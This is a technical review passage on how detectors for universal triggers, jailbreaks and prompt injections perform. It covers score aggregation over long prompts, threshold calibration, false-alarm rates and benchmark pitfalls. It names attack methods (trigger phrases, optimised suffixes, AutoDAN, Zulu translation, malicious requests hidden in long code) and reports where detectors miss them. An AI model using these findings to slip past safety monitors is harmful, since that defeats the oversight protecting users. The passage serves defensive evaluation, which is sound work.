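Chen and colleagues proposed a correction for short texts in LBD-UAA, their detector designed to detect universal triggers. These triggers are short word sequences that an attacker computes once and adds to any text of a given class. For example, putting "ransacked sorriest garbage" in front of positive SST-2 sentences reduced the BiLSTM's accuracy on them to 14.5%.

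LBD-UAA removes each word in turn and computes a value from the classifier's loss on the remaining text. Trigger words tend to have unusually low values. The detector flags a text if its highest and lowest values differ by more than 1.2. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the highest F1 on SST-2 and AG News.

The table gives the results in percent. MR is another name for the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. The third row is calculated from the precision and recall that the paper reports for each class. DARCY, one of the comparison detectors, modifies the classifier so that triggers tend to exploit weak points the defender has planted.

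| | SST-2 (19 words) | MR (20 words) | AG News (44 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBD-UAA, recall | 99.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| LBD-UAA, reported false-positive rate | 28.6 | 16.8 | 6.8 |
| LBD-UAA, false-positive rate from precision and recall | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| DARCY, reported false-positive rate | 3.2 | 2.9 | 9.3 |

LBD-UAA's reported false-alarm rates are higher on both short datasets. Chen and colleagues give much the same reason as Mosca and colleagues, which is that some words carry a lot of weight when a text has few of them. This effect must be strong, because LBD-UAA compares a text's highest and lowest values and should otherwise raise fewer false alarms on short texts. A long text has more values, so its highest and lowest are likely to lie further apart by chance.

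The false-positive rates of SST-2 and MR differ by almost 12 points, although both consist of film-review sentences of the same length. The paper's precision and recall imply an even larger difference and put MR close to AG News. Because the two sets of figures disagree, the evidence that short texts cause false alarms comes mostly from SST-2. DARCY showed the opposite pattern, with more false alarms on the longer news items.

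To reduce false alarms on the two short datasets, Chen and colleagues added a second limit, which they set by averaging the lowest word value from every text in a dataset. This cut the false-positive rate by about half on average, without a marked loss of recall. (The English abstract says "to 50%", but the Chinese text makes clear that the rate fell by about 50%.) If the reduction applies to the reported rates, they would fall to about 14% on SST-2 and 8% on MR.

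The new limit comes from the whole dataset, so it may correct for peculiarities other than text length. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the same condition would also help on AG News. A deployed detector would need a rule for which texts count as short, and a limit that also works for short texts from other sources.

### Averages and maxima over long inputs

Language models can now process prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker can hide a short malicious request in a large amount of harmless text, such as a software project. A detector that scores every token has to combine the scores into one.

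Averaging token scores dilutes an attack in a long prompt. Suppose a malicious request contains 50 tokens that each score 1, and every harmless token scores 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.005 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, so a threshold that works for short prompts would miss the attack in the long one.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, since one suspicious stretch is enough to give the whole prompt a high score. But every additional stretch is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 windows is

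1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

To keep the false-positive rate for the whole prompt at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one window in 10,000. For a prompt with 100,000 windows, the limit would be about one in ten million.

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but this may not be enough in a long text. If a prompt contains 50 malicious tokens, each with 100 times the weight of a harmless one, they make up 99% of the total weight when the prompt has 100 tokens, 33% when it has 10,000, and about 0.6% when it has 900,000.

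### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested these ways of combining scores on much longer texts. Its probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of the requests also use a jailbreak.

Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on both short and long ones. Every threshold was chosen on short texts. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000. The long attacks had malicious requests at the beginning or end of a large body of code, or just before its last part.

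They compared several designs:

- The mean probe averages a linear score over all tokens.
- The attention probe uses a learned weighted average.
- The moving-average probe gives half the weight to the current token and half to the previous average, then takes the maximum.
- MultiMax has several scoring units, called heads. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up.
- The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average over every ten neighbouring tokens and takes the maximum over all windows.

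The table gives error rates in percent. "Harmless" refers to ordinary coding prompts in these tests.

| Detector | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Moving average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
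| Rolling window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |

The mean and attention probes missed nearly all the long attacks. The attention probe missed 88% of them and raised no false alarms, as one would expect from dilution. Kramár and colleagues write that this probe raises too many false alarms on long texts, but their own results contradict this.

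The designs based on a maximum caught almost all the long attacks, but most of these designs also raised far more false alarms. The rolling-window probe, which averages over ten tokens, largely avoided this increase. A single unusual token can produce a high maximum, but it has less effect on a ten-token average. A malicious request usually extends over more than ten tokens, so averaging lowers its score only slightly.

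The rolling-window probe flagged 1.2% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. It would have flagged about 47% if every stretch of 10,000 tokens had an independent 0.7% chance of triggering it. Most of the additional code was evidently much less likely to cause a false alarm than the original prompts were.

Nearly all the published miss rates on long attacks correspond to whole numbers out of 231, which suggests that the test included 231 long attacks and that the rolling-window probe missed seven. The Wilson interval for 7 out of 231 runs from 1.5% to 6.1%, which is narrow enough to distinguish this probe from the mean and attention probes, but not to rank the better designs.

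Training on long texts also solved the problem for the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the training program had to keep moving data in and out. Changing how the probe combines scores gave similar results without the extra cost.

A detector can miss long attacks even if it does not average scores. Kramár and colleagues also asked language models to read the prompts and classify them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks and 11% of the short ones.

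The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks in which a conversation became malicious over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. A detector that takes the maximum over short windows may miss an attack if no single window looks malicious. The moving-average probe missed only 5% of these attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

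The rolling-window probe also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, but only 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreak methods. However, Kramár and colleagues stress that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the detector. These results cover only prompts related to cyberattacks. Attention probes performed well in further tests on public datasets, where training and test data came from the same distribution. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could detect a problem partway through the model's answer.

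### Tests that isolate length

A tester can first divide the results from one dataset, where the task is the same throughout, into length bands such as under 25 words, 25–49, 50–99 and 100 or more. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate for each band shows whether errors cluster in short or long texts. Each band needs enough texts, since a recall of 90% measured on 50 adversarial texts has a margin of error of about ±8 points. The bands may still differ in ways other than length, because people who write three-line reviews may write differently from those who write three paragraphs.

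Testing the same reviews at several lengths helps separate the effect of length from other differences between datasets. A tester could cut IMDb reviews to 80, 40 and 20 words, keep the excerpts that the target model still classifies correctly, and then attack them. The cut has to come before the attack, because cutting an adversarial text could remove the altered words. Choosing excerpts that contain an opinion also helps, since the first 20 words of a review may only introduce the plot.

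Cutting IMDb reviews to 20 words would directly test whether short length explains the drop in performance on Rotten Tomatoes. If the false-positive rate of the WDR detector trained on IMDb rose to around 36% on these excerpts, short length would be enough to explain the drop. If it stayed near 10%, the cause would more likely be the style or difficulty of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences. Cutting AG News items to 20 words as well would show whether short length affects topic classification less than sentiment classification.

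A tester can study long inputs by leaving an attack unchanged and adding increasing amounts of harmless text around it. The harmless examples need the same kind of padding, or the detector could use the padding to tell the classes apart. The position of the attack should vary too. If the target is a text classifier, the tester also has to check that the attack still works, because the added text may restore the correct prediction.

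Kramár and colleagues made their long harmless prompts by adding code to harmless prompts from the short test, so the two false-positive rates are closely comparable. But their long attacks used different malicious requests from the short ones. The rolling-window probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones, perhaps only because the requests in the long test were easier to recognise.

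Adversarial and harmless texts should also have similar lengths within each test. For word-substitution attacks, pairing each altered text with its original largely ensures this. Universal triggers add words, and jailbreaks can be much longer than ordinary questions, so a detector may learn to flag long texts. To prevent this, testers can match each attack with a harmless text of about the same length. They can then check the match by using word count alone as a detector score. If its AUROC is far from 0.5, length still partly distinguishes adversarial texts from harmless ones.

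Tehabsim and colleagues include a perplexity detector that scores windows of text. With its threshold set for 5% false positives on curated instructions, the detector flagged 12–17% of harmless messages from real users. Without results by length, we cannot tell how much of the increase comes from differences in message length.

Finally, a tester can train separate detectors on short and long versions of the same texts and test each on both. The transfer loss on the short versions shows whether adding short texts to the training data would help or whether the detector needs a different signal.

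## Does an alarm threshold set in one setting hold in another?

An operator has to set a detector's alarm threshold before using it, based on the texts available at the time. If the harmless texts later change, the same threshold may produce far more false alarms.

### Setting a threshold from harmless texts

The usual method requires no attacks. The operator collects a calibration set *C* of harmless texts, computes the detector score *s*(*x*) of each, and decides what share α of harmless texts the detector may flag. This share is the false-positive budget. The threshold is then

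τ = *Q*₁₋α({*s*(*x*) : *x* in *C*}),

where *Q*₁₋α is the quantile that a share α of the scores exceed. With 200 texts and a budget of 5%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, so ten texts exceed it.

A strict false-positive budget requires a large calibration set. With a 1% budget and 200 calibration texts, only two texts lie above the threshold, so its position depends on a few unusual texts. On new texts from the same source, the false-positive rate would usually fall between 0.3% and 3.6%. With 1,000 calibration texts, the range narrows to about 0.5–1.8%.

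Using more texts from one source to set the threshold doesn't help if the detector will receive texts from another. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow the same curve with mean 3. A threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms and detects 91% of attacks. If a new group of users writes harmless prompts that score 0.5 higher on average, the same threshold flags 12.6% of them, while AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. Raising the threshold restores the 5% false alarm rate, but detection drops to 80%.

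AUROC would not change at all if the attack scores also rose by 0.5, but the false-positive rate would still be 12.6%.

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect for four detectors that use a language model's internal signals, with a perplexity detector as a baseline. MTK compares a prompt's representations with those of stored prompts, and GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients. HiddenDetect looks for representations related to refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe trained on MTK's stored prompts. The team ran all five detectors on the chat models Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

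The researchers set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, the curated set of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. The table gives the resulting false-positive rates in percent.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
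| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

Nineteen of the 20 rates exceeded 5%. The same was true on WildChat, the other collection of real users' messages. HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed below 5% on both, but it detected only 3.7% of attacks.

Some of the excess could be due to chance, since 200 prompts give only a rough estimate of the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push a measured rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table exceed that. They also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample. These thresholds gave fewer false alarms than the one from Dolly, so the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number.

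MTK and the linear probe exceeded the budget partly because their stored harmless examples include 300 other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts resemble these examples and get low scores, so a threshold set on them is too low for prompts from other sources. GradSafe and perplexity have no such examples, but they exceeded the budget too. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so disguised attacks in the real traffic were not the cause either.

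Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. An operator with no traffic yet would therefore do better to set its threshold on real messages from another service than on curated instructions.

Setting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also lowered MTK's detection rate on Llama-2, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak, from 96.5% to 57.0%. In one family, nanoGCG, which adds a string of optimised characters to a request, MTK caught 39 of 42 prompts with the Dolly threshold and 18 with the ToxicChat threshold.

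Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead of Dolly also reversed which detector caught more attacks on Llama-2. With the Dolly thresholds, MTK's detection rate was 19 percentage points higher than GradSafe's, but MTK raised three times as many false alarms on ToxicChat. With the ToxicChat thresholds, both had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and GradSafe's detection rate was 13 points higher.

### High AUROC with few detections

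Even at about the same false-positive rate, a detector can generally score an attack family's prompts above harmless ones and still miss most of them. For SAA, the family that adds an adversarial suffix to a jailbreak template, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 but detected only 11.4% of the prompts at the 5% false-positive budget. If attack and harmless scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would correspond to about 72% detection at that budget.

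This happens because the SAA prompts have very similar scores. An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher than an SAA prompt. If all SAA prompts had nearly the same score, a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed would lie just above them and miss them all, while a slightly lower threshold would catch them all.

Detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate on the test prompts rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 harmless prompts out of 500. Another calibration sample could therefore have given a much higher detection rate than 11.4%. On Llama-3, by contrast, MTK detected 0.2% of SAA prompts with an AUROC of 0.918, which Tehabsim and colleagues describe as a stable miss.

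AUROC can reveal little about such a case. When the suffix was removed from the SAA prompts in the larger set with 850 different requests, MTK's AUROC on Llama-2 rose only from 0.940 to 0.979, while detection rose from 11.2% to 93.5%.

Other attacks besides SAA also combined a high AUROC with a low detection rate. On Mistral, MTK had an AUROC of about 0.93 for both AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates, and DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, but it detected only 11% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of DrAttack prompts. In 11 of the 16 pairings of a model-internal detector with a language model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a detection rate below 20%. With SAA left out, this was still true of nine pairings, and in eight of those the missed families included requests translated into Zulu.

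Changing the threshold can't fix other misses, because the detector ranks the prompts wrongly. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so it nearly always rated SAA prompts as less harmful than real users' messages.

### A budget of 1%

Tehabsim and colleagues consider 1% a more realistic limit for deployment. The table shows how the five detectors performed on Llama-3, averaged over the twelve families, with thresholds from ToxicChat.

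| Detector | AUROC | Detected at 5% budget | Detected at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The linear probe's 41.6% is the highest average of any model-internal detector on any of the four models. MTK has the best AUROC in the table, but at the 1% budget it detects less than half as many attacks as the probe and only slightly more than perplexity does.

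Perplexity does this well because it detects one kind of attack very well and most others poorly. At the 1% false-positive budget, it caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, while the other four detectors each caught at most 0.2%. It misses fluent attacks because their perplexity is ordinary. Perplexity and the other detectors could therefore complement each other, but running both kinds would mean dividing the false-positive budget between them.

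The results should not serve as a ranking of detectors. The researchers had to adapt GradSafe to every model except Llama-2, and they used a version of HiddenDetect adapted to text-only models. MTK's published code lacks the procedure for setting its threshold, so they could only approximate the original. Some families are also small. One of the three that use persuasive paraphrases has 19 prompts but counts as much towards the average as a family with 500.

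WildChat's labels come from an automatic classifier, so some prompts labelled harmless may be harmful. All the attacks were published jailbreaks, and none had been optimised against the detectors. An attacker who adapts to the detectors would presumably evade them more often, so the detection rates are more likely too high than too low for such attacks, but the finding about false alarms does not depend on the attacks.

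### Precision when attacks are rare

How strict the budget should be depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of incoming texts are attacks, and a detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

In one test in its training configuration, WDR caught 95.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10.5% of the original texts. Mosca and colleagues used a test set in which half the texts were attacks, so these rates give a precision of 90%. At the same rates, if 100 of 10,000 incoming texts were attacks, WDR would catch about 95 of them and flag about 1,040 of the 9,900 harmless texts. Precision would be 8.4%, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. If only one text in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be under 1%.

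If 1% of texts are attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the alarms to be real. Improving recall can hardly help, since even 100% recall would raise precision only to 8.8%.

Mosca and colleagues also tried lower thresholds. Their detector gives each text a probability of being adversarial and normally flags those above 0.5.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, 50% attacks | Precision, 1% attacks |
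|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 10.5% | 90% | 8.4% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | 12.5% | 89% | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 97.6% | 14.1% | 87% | 6.5% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 17.7% | 85% | 5.3% |

The first two columns of results come from the paper, and the precision figures are calculated from them. The paper reports a smaller drop in precision, from 92.5% to 91.5%, apparently because it averages precision over both classes. It suggests lowering the threshold where missed attacks would be disastrous, particularly if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm.

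In the stream of 10,000 texts, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would catch about three more attacks but raise about 710 more false alarms. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but probably not if a person has to read every flagged text.

### F1 and the share of attacks

F1 for the adversarial class also depends on the share of texts that are attacks, π, and a useless detector can score high when that share is large. A program that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.02 if 1% of texts are attacks, 0.67 if half are, and 0.985 if 97% are.

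The last case comes from a real test. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared low-compute, word-based classifiers with neural networks for detecting jailbreaks. Their test on new sources contains 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, and they point out that flagging everything would score 0.985.

Their best detector there, the small neural network Mamba-130M, scored 0.981. The table compares it with a larger network, Gemma-2-2B, and a word-based support vector machine (SVM). The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall. The last column gives the estimated macro-averaged F1 if the test set had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts.

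| Detector | F1 in the paper | Recall | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated macro F1, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.985 | 100% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.981 | 97.5% | 41% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.795 | 66.5% | 21% | 0.73 |
| SVM | 0.424 | 27.0% | 7% | 0.55 |

Majhi and colleagues write that Mamba-130M maintains "genuine discrimination" on these sources. It flags attacks far more often than harmless prompts, but it also flags about 41 of the 100 harmless ones. Its lead over Gemma-2-2B shrinks from 19 points to about 5 on balanced data, because false alarms barely affect the original F1. With only 100 harmless prompts, the 41% rate has a margin of error of about ten points.

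If a paper reports recall and the false-positive rate separately, a reader can combine them with whatever share of attacks seems realistic.

### Three held-out sets with different harmless texts

In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda showed how much the choice of test set can change the verdict on a detector. They trained their detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three new sets, each half attacks:

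- The broad set has 384 direct requests for harmful content from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.
- The hard-negative set has 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, which deliberately contain words typical of injections, such as "ignore".
- The standard set has 3,986 prompts from the Qualifire collection of injections and harmless prompts.

The table gives macro-averaged F1, with the share of attacks detected at a 5% false-alarm rate in brackets. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training splits. The word-count detector is a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa are neural networks trained for the task.

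| Test set | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 59.5 (62.5) | 95.4 (95.7) | 93.5 (94.5) |
| Broad | 49.6 (27.8) | 74.8 (58.3) | 75.3 (52.2) |
| Hard-negative | 80.8 (54.5) | 63.6 (34.8) | 73.1 (60.0) |
| Standard | 67.3 (15.5) | 64.3 (30.8) | 63.7 (29.3) |

The word-count detector does worst on the training sources and the broad set but has the highest F1 on the hard-negative set. On that set, DeBERTa detects 60.0% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, 5.5 points more than the word-count detector. But DeBERTa's detection rate has a standard deviation of 37 points over the three splits, so the difference is little evidence that DeBERTa is better.

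The harmless texts explain at least one of the changes. Akinrele and Gowda gave the word-count detector extra features that mark suspicious phrases, such as commands to disregard rules or mentions of the system prompt. These features raised its F1 on the broad set from 49.6% to 56.3%. But on the hard-negative set, its detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 54.5% to 4.7%, presumably because the harmless prompts there contain similar phrases. The cause of the differences between whole test sets is less clear, because the attacks change along with the harmless texts. Testing the same injections against both Alpaca and NotInject would separate the two effects.

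A released detector varied just as much. LLM Guard, a toolkit for screening prompts, uses a classifier from the company ProtectAI that Akinrele and Gowda did not retrain. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 33.3% of the attacks in the standard set, more than any detector in the table, but only 0.3% (one attack in 339) in the hard-negative set.

The two figures in each cell also use thresholds set in different ways. For F1, Akinrele and Gowda chose one threshold on 149 validation prompts and froze it. For detection at 5% false alarms, they took the threshold from each test set's own scores. The detection figure therefore shows what a detector could achieve with a threshold fitted to the new texts, but not whether a threshold chosen on the validation prompts would have kept false alarms at 5%.

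*Confidently Wrong* (2026) applies a stricter procedure to the same ProtectAI classifier and two detectors from Meta. It sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on ordinary harmless prompts and keeps that threshold fixed for every new test.

A rough calculation suggests that a frozen threshold lowered RoBERTa's accuracy a good deal on the standard set. Its AUROC was 0.84, which would allow about 76% accuracy at the best threshold if the scores followed two equal bell curves, but its actual accuracy was 68%. A simpler detector based on sentence embeddings had a lower AUROC of 0.80 but reached 72% accuracy, about as much as that AUROC allows. Akinrele and Gowda also suspect poorly calibrated scores, though they did not test this separately.

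The validation prompts may have contributed. Only 41 of the 149 were harmless, and the threshold that maximises F1 depends on the share of attacks, which was 72% in validation and 50% in the new tests. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the harmless prompts' scores avoids this dependence.

### When a new threshold helps

A threshold can stop working when only the format changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail for software agents on replies from two models, Luna and Sol. The threshold produced no alarms on 192 legitimate calibration replies from either model. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). Chance cannot explain these rates, because even with a threshold set at the highest of 192 calibration scores, the false-positive rate on replies similar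 to the calibration set would exceed 1.6% only about one time in 20. The stricter threshold had also reduced detections of real problems in Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to 1.

If a detector reads a language model's internal representations, changing the model can make its alarm threshold unreliable even when the texts stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps the prompts fixed and replaces the model, as a provider might do without warning. A probe with a threshold set for 1% false alarms can then flag far more harmless prompts or far fewer. A rise in false alarms is noticeable because users complain. A drop is easy to mistake for an improvement when it can mean that attacks now score below the threshold too.

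In such cases the operator can often keep the detector and reset the threshold using new harmless texts. *SpecGuard* (2026) recommends this for a related task, detecting inputs that activate a hidden trigger planted in a model during training. The normal range of its score differed between mathematics, programming, conversation and summarisation, but inputs with the trigger still scored differently from ordinary ones in all four. Summarisation was the hardest, with an AUROC of 0.874.

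Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* proposes comparing each prompt with its own paraphrases instead of with a fixed calibration set. If a harmless prompt's score is equally likely to take any rank among those of 19 paraphrases, it will be the highest of the 20 only 5% of the time. Flagging a prompt only when it scores highest therefore limits false alarms to 5% for any detector, however its scores are distributed, as long as the paraphrases are interchangeable with the original.

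Resetting the threshold helps less when harmless texts score as high as attacks. *PIDS-Bench* found that detectors trained on injections gave near-certain attack scores to some harmless prompts that contained security vocabulary but no instruction to override anything. A threshold high enough to pass such prompts would also pass many injections. *PIDS-Bench* attributes the problem to what the detectors learned, so an operator whose traffic includes such prompts would need a detector trained on better examples.
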